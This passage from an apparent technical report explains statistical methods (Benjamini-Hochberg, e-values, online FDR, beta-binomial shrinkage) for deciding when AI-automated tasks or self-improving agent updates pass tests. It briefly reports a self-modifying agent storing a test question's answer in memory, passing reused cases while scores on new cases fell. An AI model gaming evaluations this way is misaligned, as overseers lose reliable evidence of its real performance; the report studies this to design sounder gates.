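The results therefore depend on which tasks the organisation puts in the same family, and no formula determines the grouping. Benjamini and Hochberg discuss a trial of two treatments for heart attacks. They divided its 40 hypotheses into four families: 11 comparisons of the patients at the start, 8 on whether the blocked artery had reopened, 6 on whether it closed again, and 15 on cardiac and other events after treatment. They corrected only within the last family, which included deaths in hospital.

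The p-value for deaths was 0.0095. At a 5% limit, Bonferroni's cut-off for 15 comparisons is 0.0033, so three findings pass and the one on deaths does not. Benjamini-Hochberg also accepts the finding on deaths, because its p-value is the fourth smallest and is below 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.013. If the family had included all 40 hypotheses, Bonferroni would have kept only two of the three.

For task promotion, a sensible family is a set of tasks whose share of wrong promotions someone will answer for. If a finance department wants to say that at most 10% of its promoted payment tasks are unfit, it needs to treat those tasks as a separate family. If they were grouped with hundreds of simple form-filling tasks, the forms could make the promotion threshold for payment tasks less strict, and most of the wrong promotions could be payment tasks even if the overall share stayed low. Separate families also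 let the organisation set a stricter limit where mistakes do more harm.

But the tasks can be split into too many families. If each of the 400 tasks were its own family with a 10% limit, the organisation would be running 400 uncorrected tests at 10%. It would allow five failures per task and promote about 98 fit tasks and 19 unfit ones, so 16% of its promotions would be false. A very small family has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it has few correct promotions to offset a false one.

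The organisation should settle the families, the limit and the number of runs before it sees any results. Otherwise, someone who wants a borderline task to pass can look for a grouping that lets it through. Each family also has to be complete before the calculation starts, because Benjamini-Hochberg needs the full batch of p-values (Zrnic, 2019, *Controlling false discoveries in large-scale experimentation*). Tasks that arrive one at a time therefore need other methods.

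### Tests whose error rate holds only on average

All of this assumes that each task's p-value is valid on its own. That may not be true when an organisation uses one automatic judge for every task and sets its pass mark on pooled cases. The judge could be too lenient on some tasks and too strict on others, while its errors balance out across the portfolio.

Armstrong (2026), in *False Discovery Rate Adjustments for Average Significance Level Controlling Tests*, asks whether a weaker requirement is good enough. The requirement is that, for every cut-off t, the expected number of unfit tasks with p-values at or below t is at most mt. Individual unfit tasks may pass more often than they should, as long as others pass rarely enough to keep the expected number within this limit.

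Armstrong proves that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still keeps the FDR at or below q in the limit as the number of tasks grows, under two main conditions. First, the tests must be at most weakly dependent on one another. Second, there must be some cut-off at which a steady share of all the tasks passes and the proportion of false passes among them is below q. The result therefore does not cover portfolios in which almost no task deserves promotion.

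With a fixed number of tasks, the guarantee can fail even if the tests are independent. Armstrong constructs an example with no fit tasks, in which two of the p-values fall just where the procedure is most likely to accept them. At q = 10%, the FDR in this example is at least 10.25%. Barber and Samworth show that the FDR for independent tests is never more than 1.93 times the target, and they found a case where it is 7/6 of the target. For a 10% target, these correspond to FDRs of 19.3% and 11.7%. If the tests are positively dependent, the excess can grow with the logarithm of the number of tasks.

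A stricter variant, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, keeps its guarantee for any number of tasks and any dependence. It divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 6.6 for 400 tasks. In the 200-run example it would usually allow two failures and promote about 68 fit tasks, 18 fewer than Benjamini-Hochberg. Storey's method is unsuitable here because it can exceed the limit however many tasks there are, as Armstrong shows. It assumes that the expected number of false promotions is at most m₀t, but the average requirement bounds it only by mt.

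The requirement is also hard to meet because it has to hold at every cut-off. An organisation might check that its judge wrongly passes 5% of unfit tasks on average, but Benjamini-Hochberg often relies on p-values of 0.01 or less, and such a check gives very little evidence about the error rate there. False promotions would also tend to be the tasks on which the judge is most lenient, so the same kinds of task would be wrongly promoted round after round.

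## Retests and tests that never end

A promotion test limits luck only if the organisation runs it once. In the 400-task example, an unfit task with 90% reliability has a 3.4% chance of passing a test of 50 runs. If the organisation retests the task each time it fails, the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.966²⁰, or about 50%. Nearly all of the 100 fit tasks pass within the first three rounds, so later rounds promote almost only unfit tasks. About a third of the promoted tasks are unfit after five rounds, and about 60% are unfit after 20.

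A rule that checks every new window automatically retests a task, and can end up testing it 20 times, which few organisations would plan to do. In the earlier example of Weber and Taneja's rule, the task with a 10% error rate has a 97% chance of meeting both numerical conditions at least once in its first 12 windows (240 outputs). Once it meets them, only the person who authorises the promotion can stop it.

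The same thing happens inside a single test if someone checks the results as they come in. At the 5% level, a task can pass with no failures in 59 runs, one in 93, two in 124 or three in 153. Each rule is valid if chosen in advance. If the organisation instead checks at all four points and promotes at the first pass, a task with exactly 95% reliability has a 10.6% chance of promotion. With endless checking, that task would be certain to pass eventually.

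### Betting against the null hypothesis

Some tests stay valid no matter how often someone checks the results. They rely on *e-values*, which measure evidence as the winnings from a bet. An e-value is never negative, and its average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against the null hypothesis.

For a promotion test, suppose a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes 80% of it on the success of each run. The odds are fair for a task with exactly 95% reliability, so a winning stake earns a profit of 5/95 of its size. A success then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.042 and a failure multiplies it by 0.2. At 95% reliability, the average multiplier is

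0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1

The gambler's wealth shrinks on average if the task is less reliable than that, and grows if the task is reliable enough. The organisation promotes the task when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error limit.

By *Ville's inequality*, the probability that an unfit task's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Suppose α is 1/20 and the gambler stops on reaching 20. No stopping rule can make a fair or unfavourable game profitable on average, so the average final wealth is at most the starting wealth of 1. If the gambler reaches 20 with probability p, the average is at least 20p, so p is at most 1/20. The argument holds for any number of runs, and the organisation can check after every one.

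| Failures so far | Runs needed if fixed in advance | Runs needed with betting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |
| 3 | 153 | 193 |

Being able to stop at any time requires 14 more runs than the single 59-run test for a task that never fails, and each failure takes about 39 successes to offset. In return, a task that is reliable enough can still pass after early failures. A task with 99% reliability eventually passes, after about 122 runs on average, whereas it has a 45% chance of failing the 59-run test. A task with 90% reliability has only about a 0.05% chance of ever passing.

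A stake of 80% makes wealth grow fastest when a task is 99% reliable, but wealth shrinks in the long run if reliability is below about 97.5%. This bet would therefore usually miss a task with 97% reliability, even though the task is fit. A 40% stake suits that task best, and even then the average wait is about 600 runs. An organisation that does not know what reliability to expect can divide the starting wealth among several stakes and add up the results. The guarantee still holds.

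The guarantee also requires the gambler to carry earlier losses forward. If the organisation resets the wealth to 1 after a bad start, the task gets another chance of up to 5% of a false pass, and the organisation is again retesting until the task passes. When nothing about the AI or the work has changed, a retest should continue the old bet. When the organisation has installed a new model or rewritten the instructions, the old runs came from a different system, so a new bet is reasonable, but the organisation has to count it as another test.

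### Sharing an error limit among tests that keep arriving

New tasks and new versions of old ones may keep arriving for years, but each bet guards against false promotion of only one task, and Benjamini-Hochberg needs a complete batch. *Online* FDR methods give a decision on each test as it arrives and keep the expected share of promotions that are false below the limit throughout.

They manage an error budget. In LORD, one of the earlier methods, each test spends part of the budget and each promotion pays some of it back, so a run of successes makes the next tests easier to pass. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, propose a method called e-LOND that gets a similar effect with a simpler formula. Before any testing, the organisation chooses an FDR limit q and gives the test in position t a share γₜ of it, with all the shares adding up to at most 1. If it has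 promoted R tasks so far, the next test has the level

αₜ = q × γₜ × (R + 1)

and the task needs a wealth of 1/αₜ.

Suppose the organisation expects at most 400 tests and divides a 10% limit equally among them. The first test has a level of 0.025%, the same as under Bonferroni, so the task has to reach a wealth of 4,000, which takes 202 runs without a failure. After 85 promotions, the level is 2.15% and 94 runs without a failure are enough. If the organisation can't say how many tests there will be, the shares have to shrink over time, and a long period without promotions makes later tests very hard to pass.

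The proof is short. Suppose test t concerns an unfit task. If the task is promoted, it adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final false share, because there are then at least R + 1 promotions. Promotion requires the e-value Eₜ to be at least 1/αₜ, which makes αₜEₜ at least 1. The contribution to the false share is therefore never more than

αₜEₜ ÷ (R + 1) = q × γₜ × Eₜ

The number of promotions cancels, as it does in the proof for Benjamini-Hochberg. Since Eₜ averages at most 1, this test adds at most qγₜ on average, and all the tests together add at most q.

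This argument doesn't require the tests to be independent. The older LOND method uses the same levels with p-values, but its guarantee holds only if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a particular way. A version of LOND that allows any kind of dependence between p-values has to use much stricter levels. In simulations with 1,000 tests, Xu and Ramdas found that e-LOND made more discoveries than that stricter version. It also overtook a variant of LORD once each test depended on roughly 150 to 250 neighbours on either side.

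### Two experiments on self-improving agents

Most of the evidence on how such rules work with AI comes from agents that modify themselves. A *proposer*, usually a language model, suggests a change to the agent's instructions, memory or tools, and a *gate* decides whether to keep it. The common "greedy" gate keeps any change that raises the score on a small set of test cases, and it may reuse those cases for dozens of comparisons.

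*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested a gate based on betting. The gate runs the old and new versions on the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It stakes half its wealth on the new version winning each remaining question, and accepts the change if the wealth reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough. The agents were small Qwen2.5 models answering school mathematics questions, 40 for the gate and 120 others to check its decisions. An accepted change counted as false if accuracy on the 120 questions did not rise.

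In one setting, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large, real improvement. The greedy gate accepted about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. PACE accepted only the real improvement. In the other setting, there was no large improvement to find, and the agent's answers varied randomly. The greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, while PACE accepted about two changes in nine runs. Under the greedy gate, the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

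The second range is so high partly because there was almost nothing good to accept, as in a portfolio with no fit tasks. The comparison shows that accepting every apparent gain is harmful, but it is weaker evidence for betting in particular. A paired test with a fixed number of questions did just as well in the planted setting, and every statistical gate accepted less than one change per run in the other. PACE's main advantage was that it could stop early, which let it use about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy gate. Its caution was a disadvantage when the planted handicap was milder, and PACE gained 14 points while the greedy gate gained 18.

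In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) built a gate called TRUST that uses online FDR control. They ran it for 30 rounds on three benchmarks with two models, repeating each combination five times. The benchmarks covered questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, reading comprehension with some arithmetic, and programming. Each round used up to 40 cases from a pool of 200, and they measured the results on 300 separate cases.

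TRUST starts with an error budget, 30% in these experiments. In round t it spends a fraction ρₜ of the remaining budget Bₜ, and if it has accepted R updates so far, it sets the test level at

αₜ = ρₜ × Bₜ × (R + 1)

up to a fixed maximum. The charge to the budget is only αₜ ÷ (R + 1). By default, the gate spreads the remaining budget evenly over the remaining rounds, which comes to one percentage point per round. The first update then faces a 1% level and needs a wealth of 100. After four acceptances, the same charge buys a 5% level, and a wealth of 20 is enough. A language model can raise or lower the spending on each update according to how promising it looks. Poor judgement by that model wastes budget but does not break the guarantee, because the model commits to the amount before the gate sees any results.

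| Gate | Accepted updates that were inferior | Improving updates accepted | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 51% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.11% | 8% | 22.4 points |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 14% | 24.8 points |

"Inferior" here includes updates that made no difference to the test score. Nearly half of the greedy gate's accepted updates were inferior, but its final gain was only about a point below TRUST's, and it beat TRUST in two of the six combinations. The greedy gate accepted far more of the good updates than TRUST did, which offset most of the harm from the inferior ones. All the agents started with deliberate weaknesses, so large improvements were easy to find early.

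### What each guarantee covers

ZayxShawn rejected a correction across rounds as unnecessary and too cautious. An online FDR version of the gate missed the planted improvement entirely at its strictest setting. Gao and colleagues made such a correction the core of their method. The two positions are compatible because the guarantees cover different things and the experiments differed in how much there was to correct.

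PACE guarantees that each useless change has at most a 5% chance of acceptance, so 30 useless changes would produce up to 1.5 false acceptances on average. The real number can be much lower when the tests are short. If the old and new versions get different results on ten of the 40 questions, a change that makes no difference is accepted only if the new version wins the first eight of those ten, which has a probability of 0.4%. Thirty such changes would produce at least one false acceptance in only 11% of runs, so a correction for multiplicity would have prevented few errors.

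Online FDR control becomes less strict as acceptances accumulate, but ZayxShawn's planted setting contained a single large improvement. The FDR version therefore had to detect it at the starting level, with no earlier acceptances to loosen the threshold.

TRUST's runs offered more improvements, and its null hypothesis was easier to reject. The guarantee is that, on average, at most 30% of accepted updates lower the true score by 10 points or more. An update that lowers it by nine points does not count as an error. The observed 2.78% is therefore much better than the theory guarantees, and it depends on the settings. On one of the six combinations, TRUST accepted no updates when Gao and colleagues set the tolerated loss to zero. When they raised it to 15 points, 58% of the accepted updates were inferior.

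In their own comparison, PACE had a lower share of inferior updates than TRUST, so there is no evidence there that PACE let too many errors through. TRUST adds an error limit for the run as a whole, which matters for a large portfolio of tasks. When only 20 of the 400 tasks in the 200-run example were fit, about a third of the promotions from separate 5% tests were false, even though each test kept to its own limit.

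### SAGE and the Statistical Gödel Machine

SAGE (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is a gate that tests edits to an agent's instruction document. It gives the same kind of guarantee as PACE, one comparison at a time. Like PACE, it compares the old and edited versions case by case, but it uses all the cases at once and computes an exact p-value. It would accept an edit with eight wins and no losses, but not one with five wins and three losses. The gate can also count each loss more heavily than a win and cap the share of previously solved cases that an edit may break.

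That share fell in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark and stayed the same in the other. On a set of mathematics problems, for example, it fell from 36.5% to zero with DeepSeek-V4. Final scores were 8.7 points higher on average than with a gate that used only the total score. Comparing the versions case by case added 6.2 of those points, and the significance test added the other 2.5. Wang and colleagues state that they do not control errors over the whole run, because every step reuses the same validation cases.

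The Statistical Gödel Machine is at the other extreme. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test and limit the probability of even one false acceptance in the entire run. This is the family-wise error rate, extended to a sequence with no fixed end. One of their schedules gives attempt k a level of

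αₖ = δ ÷ [k(k + 1)]

These levels add up to at most δ. With δ at 5%, the first attempt is tested at 2.5%, the second at 0.83% and the tenth at 0.045%. Each attempt uses up part of δ even if it fails, and an acceptance restores none of it.

In simulations of 40 rounds, Wu and colleagues compared this method with a separate 5% test for each change. Their method accepted at least one change falsely in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for separate tests. Nearly all of the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect. Separate tests accepted a harmful change in at most one run in 2,000, so the stricter method could prevent very little harm.

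It also missed more improvements than separate tests did. It accepted 5.0 useful changes per run, compared with 5.4 for separate tests, when the best available changes were large, and 0.3 compared with 1.3 when they were small. Wu and colleagues prove that if each attempt can gather only a limited amount of evidence, a method of this kind will accept only finitely many changes, however long it runs. An organisation that promoted tasks this way for years could eventually promote almost no more.

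Gao and colleagues tested two versions of this gate. One accepted no updates, and the other accepted three in 30 runs. Their settings suggest that this was because the tests were weak. With 40 cases, one test needed an observed gain of about 32 points in the first round. Gao and colleagues instead attribute the result to the strict limit on errors across the run, but they allowed a 50% chance of error for the whole run. That gave the first attempt a level of 12.5%, looser than PACE's 5%.

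### Reusing test cases

All four gates reuse the same cases, which can lead to wrong decisions even if their arithmetic is right. Gao and colleagues ran a greedy gate that used the same 20 cases to suggest changes and to judge them. The average score on those cases rose by 24 points. The average score on new cases was 5 points above its starting level after the first round, but 2 points below it by the tenth.

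For example, after the agent failed a question about a Lady Gaga album, one accepted change stored the question and the right answer in the agent's memory. The agent passed when the question came up again. But it also retrieved the memory for other questions containing the word "album", which made it drop passages it needed. Its score on the separate test cases fell from 54.6% to 48.0%.

TRUST's correction asks for stronger evidence when a case may have been used before. The gate converts the difference between the two versions to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no difference and 0.45 means a loss of 10 points. The bet normally treats 0.45 as the break-even point. With reuse, the break-even point becomes

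0.45 + ζ × β

where ζ is the probability that the next case has appeared in an earlier round and β is an allowance for the advantage this gives. Gao and colleagues set β to 0.01. Once the gate has used the whole pool, the break-even point is 0.46, so the tolerated loss falls from 10 points to 8.

This works only if β is large enough, and Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating it from data. An allowance worth two points would be far too small for the 20-case experiment, where the scores on old and new cases differed by 26 points. TRUST's main experiments used a larger pool and should have been less affected. In one combination, the share of inferior updates rose from 10% to 23% when the correction was removed, but with five runs per setting this difference could be due to chance.

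The Statistical Gödel Machine handles the reuse of test cases by limiting its claim to performance on the pool they come from. Once the candidate is fixed, the gate draws cases at random from that pool, and Wu and colleagues prove that the test is then valid even if the same cases have been used before. An agent that had memorised every answer in the pool would correctly pass, but could still fail on new work.

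For task promotion, testing on fresh cases is a better solution and often takes little extra work, because a person already reviews every run before promotion and normal work keeps supplying new cases. The danger is greatest when an organisation rewrites the AI's instructions after reading the failures on a fixed set of 50 cases, then tests on the same 50 again.

### Accepting an update and promoting a task

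The greedy gate is used to decide whether a new version is better than the old one, so its error rates don't estimate how many promotions would be false. Promotion depends on whether the AI reaches a fixed standard. An agent can improve with every update and still succeed in only 80% of its runs, far below a 95% requirement.

Promoting a task also takes more evidence than accepting an update. PACE can accept an update after eight wins on questions that separate the two versions. Showing that a task's success rate is above 95% takes at least 73 runs with the bet described earlier, because even an unfit task may succeed nearly every time. Short tests that work well for updates would therefore miss most fit tasks, or promote many unfit ones if the organisation relaxed the threshold to compensate.

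Mistakes also have different consequences for updates and promotions. A wrongly accepted update often changes nothing, as in Wu and colleagues' simulations, but it becomes the starting point for every later comparison. Under a rule like TRUST's, small tolerated losses could add up. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on medical prediction software that calls this gradual decline "bio-creep". A false promotion does not usually make the next task less reliable, and the organisation can reverse it, but until then the task's errors go out unchecked.

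## Estimating each task's reliability with help from the others

A promotion rule gives a yes or no for each task, but an organisation also needs to know roughly how often a task will fail once nobody checks its output before use. The observed pass rate is a poor guide after a short test, since a task with ten clean runs gets a rate of 100%. *Empirical Bayes* methods give better estimates by also using the other tasks' results.

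### From Robbins to baseball

Bayesian statistics combines the data on one case with a *prior*, a distribution that describes what such cases are like before any data are collected. Usually nobody knows the prior. The statistician Herbert Robbins pointed out in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956) that when the same kind of problem comes up many times, data from the other cases can be used in place of a known prior.

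One of Robbins's formulas deals with counts of successes. For tasks with perfect scores, it estimates the reliability of those that succeeded in their first 49 runs as the share of them that also succeeded in the 50th. In the first 400-task portfolio, where 100 tasks are 99% reliable and 300 are 90% reliable, about 63 tasks would succeed in all of their first 49 runs, and on average 1.2% of those would fail the next one. The estimate is therefore 98.8% on average, which is correct, and it needs no assumption about how reliability varies across the portfolio. But 1.2% of 63 is less than one task, and if two happened to fail, the estimate would drop to about 97%.

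Charles Stein's work in the 1950s led to a stranger result, which *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, explains. Suppose someone wants to estimate several unknown quantities, each from one independent, normally distributed measurement with the same noise variance σ². The James–Stein method pulls every measurement towards the average of all N of them:

estimate = average + (1 − (N − 3) × σ² ÷ S) × (measurement − average)

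Here S is the sum of the squared distances from the average. If the measurements differ by little more than noise would produce, S is small and the pull toward the average is strong. With four or more quantities, this method gives a lower expected total squared error than using each measurement as its own estimate, whatever the true values are.

Efron and Morris (1975) tested the method on baseball in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*. They used 45 early attempts by each of 18 players to predict the players' batting averages (the share of attempts that produce a hit) for the rest of the 1970 season. After a transformation to even out the noise, the formula kept 21% of each player's distance from the group average. The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and 15 of the 18 predictions improved.

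One of the three estimates that got worse was Roberto Clemente's. He had the best early average, .400, which the method cut to .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season. Efron and Morris had wanted an unusually good hitter in the sample to test the method on an extreme case. The theorem guarantees a smaller total error, but the error for any one player can still increase.

### The beta-binomial model

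Each test run either succeeds or fails, so the results are not normally distributed, and tasks may have different numbers of runs. The *beta-binomial model* allows for both. It assumes that reliability varies across the portfolio according to a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density at reliability r is proportional to rᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − r)ᵇ⁻¹. The average reliability is a ÷ (a + b), and a larger a + b means that the tasks are more alike.

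The portfolio's own counts determine a and b. Under the model, a task with n runs has y successes with probability

C(n, y) × B(a + y, b + n − y) ÷ B(a, b)

where C(n, y) is the number of ways to arrange y successes among n runs and B is a standard function called the beta function. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, choose the values that make the observed counts of all the tasks together most probable.

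A rough calculation by hand can also estimate the spread of true pass rates. Suppose 400 tasks have 50 runs each, and their observed pass rates average 90% with a variance of 0.0060. Sampling noise accounts for about 0.0017 of that, leaving 0.0043 for real differences between tasks. For a Beta distribution, a + b equals average × (1 − average) ÷ variance − 1, which is about 20 when the variance is 0.0043. The true pass rates therefore roughly follow Beta(18, 2), which puts about 75% of tasks below a 95% requirement.

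The estimate for a single task is then

(a + successes) ÷ (a + b + runs)

as if every task had started with 20 earlier runs, 18 of them successful. The model also gives the whole range of likely reliabilities for the task, which follows a Beta(a + successes, b + failures) distribution. The part of that distribution at or below 95% is the probability that the task is unfit.

| Test result | Observed pass rate | Estimated reliability | Probability of being unfit |
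|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 0.971 | 13% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 0.933 | 57% |
| 196 of 200 | 98% | 0.973 | 3.5% |

The task with four failures comes out best because its 200 runs leave much less room for luck than 50 clean ones do. Ten clean runs hardly change the starting odds. The estimate alone should not decide a promotion, since the first task's estimate of 0.971 is comfortably above the bar, but there is still a 13% chance that its true reliability is below it.

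Each task's estimated reliability keeps runs ÷ (runs + 20) of the distance between its score and the portfolio average, so the estimate for a task with 50 runs keeps 71% of it. The same linear rule describes regression to the mean, and it is exact when reliabilities follow a Beta distribution. Because the estimates allow for regression, they also correct for some of the luck in the scores of tasks that passed.

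The three probabilities are close to the tasks' p-values, which are 0.077, 0.60 and 0.026. This is a coincidence of this portfolio, since each p-value is calculated without using the other tasks' results.

### Promoting on the probability that a task is unfit

The organisation sorts the tasks by these probabilities, from least to most likely to be unfit, and promotes down the list for as long as the average probability among the promoted tasks stays within its limit. *False discovery rate regression* (2013) explains that this average estimates the false discovery rate of the promoted set. With a 10% limit, the organisation would promote the task with 196 successes and the one with 50, whose average probability of being unfit is 8.5%. Adding the third task would raise the average to 25%.

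The limit applies to a *Bayesian FDR*. It holds on average over portfolios that fit the model, whereas the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for any fixed set of reliabilities, provided the tests are valid and independent.

The probability for one task is a form of the *local false discovery rate*, which the statistician Bradley Efron developed with colleagues for studies of thousands of genes. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) illustrates it with a prostate cancer study of 6,033 genes. Seventeen genes had test scores between 3.1 and 3.3, where chance alone would have produced about 2.7, so roughly one in six was probably a false lead. The same counting would not work for promotion tests. Genes with no link to the disease all have scores from one known distribution, but an unfit task can have any reliability up to 95%, so the organisation needs a model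 such as the Beta to supply the missing distribution.

Efron also shows that the FDR of a group is the average of its members' local rates, so the last case admitted is riskier than the group. Near the extremes of the prostate data, it was about twice as risky. For example, the task with 50 clean runs has a 13% chance of being unfit, but it gets in under a 10% limit on the group's FDR because the other task is safe enough to lower the average. Efron preferred to report only genes with a local rate of 20% or less, though he admitted that the figure was subjective. An organisation could similarly cap each task's probability of being unfit, based on the relative harm of the two errors.

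People often misread a *q-value*, the lowest FDR limit at which a case would pass, as the chance that this case is false. Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025), in *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, show in simulations that this misreading makes people systematically overconfident. The local false discovery rate is calibrated when the model is right, so about 20% of the tasks assigned a 20% chance of being unfit are unfit.

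Using the other tasks to estimate each task's reliability can also change how the tasks rank. In *Comment*, a response to Efron, Cai (2008) notes that virtually all FDR methods set a cut-off on ranked p-values. A task with 59 clean runs has a p-value of 0.048, and one with 195 successes in 200 has a p-value of 0.062, so those methods rank the first higher. But in the Beta(18, 2) portfolio, the first has a 9% chance of being unfit and the second less than 8%.

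The bigger difference is in how many tasks each method promotes. Suppose the portfolio's 400 tasks have 200 runs each and the limit is a 10% failure rate. Benjamini-Hochberg would usually allow up to two failures per task and promote about 15 tasks, almost none of them unfit. The Bayesian rule would allow up to seven, if it treats tied tasks alike, and promote about 71 tasks, about six of them unfit. The portfolio has about 98 fit tasks, so Benjamini-Hochberg misses most of them. It is stricter because it has to allow for every unfit task having a failure rate right at the limit, while the Bayesian rule estimates from the portfolio's results that most unfit tasks fail much more often.

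With only 50 runs per task, though, the Bayesian rule would promote nothing either, because even a perfect score leaves a 13% chance that the task is unfit.

The Bayesian rule can also go badly wrong when the prior has the wrong shape. In the earlier 200-run example, three quarters of the tasks are exactly 95% reliable and therefore barely unfit. A Beta distribution with the same average and spread is roughly Beta(122, 5), a smooth curve with no spike at 95%. With that prior, the rule would promote tasks with up to nine failures, about 236 in all, at an estimated average risk below 10%. About 136 of them, or 58%, would be unfit. Benjamini-Hochberg kept the false share at about 4% in the same portfolio.

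Those 136 tasks only just miss the requirement, so promoting them would do limited harm. But the organisation would believe that at most one promotion in ten was false. It could run both rules and look closely at the tasks that only one of them promotes.

### Evidence from AI evaluations

Tironi and colleagues tested the beta-binomial approach on 104 sets of results, each from one model on one benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts at every question. They used only five of the 80 attempts to predict the chance that 60 attempts would all succeed. From the same five, they also predicted the chance of at least one success, averaged over every number of attempts up to 60.

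| Questions | Average error with observed rates | Average error with the Beta model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, four contests | 12.90 points | 4.84 points |
| Competition mathematics, five other contests | 14.77 points | 6.55 points |
| 3,600 graduate-level questions | 13.65 points | 1.42 points |

Observed rates do badly because a short streak can put them far from the true rate. A model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time has a 33% chance of getting it right in all five of five attempts. The observed rate is then 100%, which implies that 60 successes in a row are certain, when the real chance is about one in 650,000. The typical set needed 15 attempts per question with the Beta model, and 35 with observed rates, to get the error down to three points.

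The Beta model lost its advantage once there were as many attempts as the prediction covered. At that point, a direct count was more accurate in all six comparisons. The method could combine up to four Beta distributions, but one was enough in 95% of fits.

These errors are for averages over a whole benchmark rather than single questions, and they come from repeating the same questions, without testing new cases. The warning about long streaks still applies. With a Beta(18, 2) prior, a task that has succeeded in 50 out of 50 runs has only a 33% chance of succeeding in all of its next 50.

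The weight of the prior matters as well. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, predicted how AI systems would do on new benchmarks from at most 31 outcomes. They set the prior's mean from public results on other benchmarks and varied its weight, a + b. Across 79 pairs of system and benchmark, a prior worth two observations did best and one worth 32 did worst. After 31 outcomes, the two-observation prior had only 6.1% of the weight. A prior mean of 50% did just as well as one calculated from millions of public responses.

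The benchmarks probably varied too much for results on one to help much in estimating reliability on another. A portfolio of similar tasks can justify a weight of 20, but an organisation should estimate the weight from its own results and not copy someone else's.

A poorly chosen prior can be worse than none. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-Agent*, describe a system that tracks how reliable an agent's reusable instructions are, and they work out when shrinkage lowers the error. For a task with reliability r and n runs, the expected squared error of the observed pass rate is r(1 − r) ÷ n. With a Beta(a, b) prior it is

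[n × r(1 − r) + (a − (a + b) × r)²] ÷ (a + b + n)²

The prior reduces noise by making the denominator larger, but it adds the squared term, which grows as the task's reliability gets further from the prior's average. The system's default is Beta(1, 1), which treats all reliabilities as equally likely. With one run, that prior lowers the error only for reliabilities between about 9% and 91%, and with many runs the range narrows to about 15% to 85%. It therefore raises the error for a task whose reliability is near a 95% requirement, however many runs there are.

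Applying the formula to 50 runs gives these typical errors, in percentage points:

| True reliability | Observed rate | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(18, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The portfolio's own prior improves the estimate for every task between 75% and 96.4% reliable, about 82% of the tasks, but worsens the estimates for the most reliable tasks.

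*Bayesian-Agent* also reports an experiment on 40 financial reasoning problems. With the system's own software, two models each solved 28 problems when it used Beta-style smoothing, and 15 and 18 when it used raw success rates. But the raw-rate runs often stopped before producing a valid answer, and the scores were closer with another agent framework, at 21 against 21 and 26 against 23. The experiment is weak evidence about shrinkage, and it tested improving instructions, not estimating reliability.

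### The objection that good tasks suffer for their company

The main objection to shrinkage is that it marks a good task down for failures that happened elsewhere. Someone who runs a task with 50 successes in 50 could fairly ask why another department's bad results should count against it. The answer depends partly on how many runs the task has. Here are the same three test results in a weak, a middling and a strong portfolio, with the estimated reliability and the probability of being unfit:

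| Test result | Beta(8, 2), average 80% | Beta(18, 2), average 90% | Beta(38, 2), average 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.900, 75% | 0.933, 57% | 0.960, 29% |
| 50 of 50 | 0.967, 20% | 0.971, 13% | 0.978, 6% |
| 196 of 200 | 0.971, 5% | 0.973, 3.5% | 0.975, 2% |

After ten runs, a task's estimated reliability depends almost entirely on the rest of the portfolio. After 200 runs, the other tasks make very little difference, so adding reviewed runs is the most dependable way to keep them from pulling down a good task's estimate, though it is also the most expensive.

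Another option is to change which other tasks inform each estimate. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* asks "Which others?", and *Simultaneous inference* (Efron, 2008) shows why the choice matters. Its example compares brain scans of six dyslexic children and six others at 15,443 points. A single Benjamini-Hochberg analysis at a 10% false discovery rate found differences at 198 points, nine of them in the back half of the brain. When Efron analysed the halves separately, he found 281 such points in the front half and none in the back. Pooling had hidden real candidates in the front half and created doubtful ones in the back.

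Efron gives a formula that connects the two kinds of analysis. In terms of tasks, for any given test score:

group's unfit rate = overall unfit rate × (group's share of the unfit tasks) ÷ (group's share of all tasks)

Suppose 10% of the tasks with a certain score are unfit. If payment tasks make up 10% of those tasks but 30% of the unfit ones, then 30% of the payment tasks with that score are unfit.

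Nobody can see which tasks are unfit. For small groups, Efron assumes that null cases have the same distribution of scores inside the group and outside it. That would often be wrong for tasks, since unfit payment tasks may fall much further short than unfit form-filling tasks. Efron also warns that a completely separate analysis of a group may need at least a few hundred cases. Tironi and colleagues had a similar problem with benchmarks of 30 questions and five attempts each, which gave 95% intervals 25 to 30 points wide. A department with 15 tasks could not fit a useful Beta distribution to those tasks alone.

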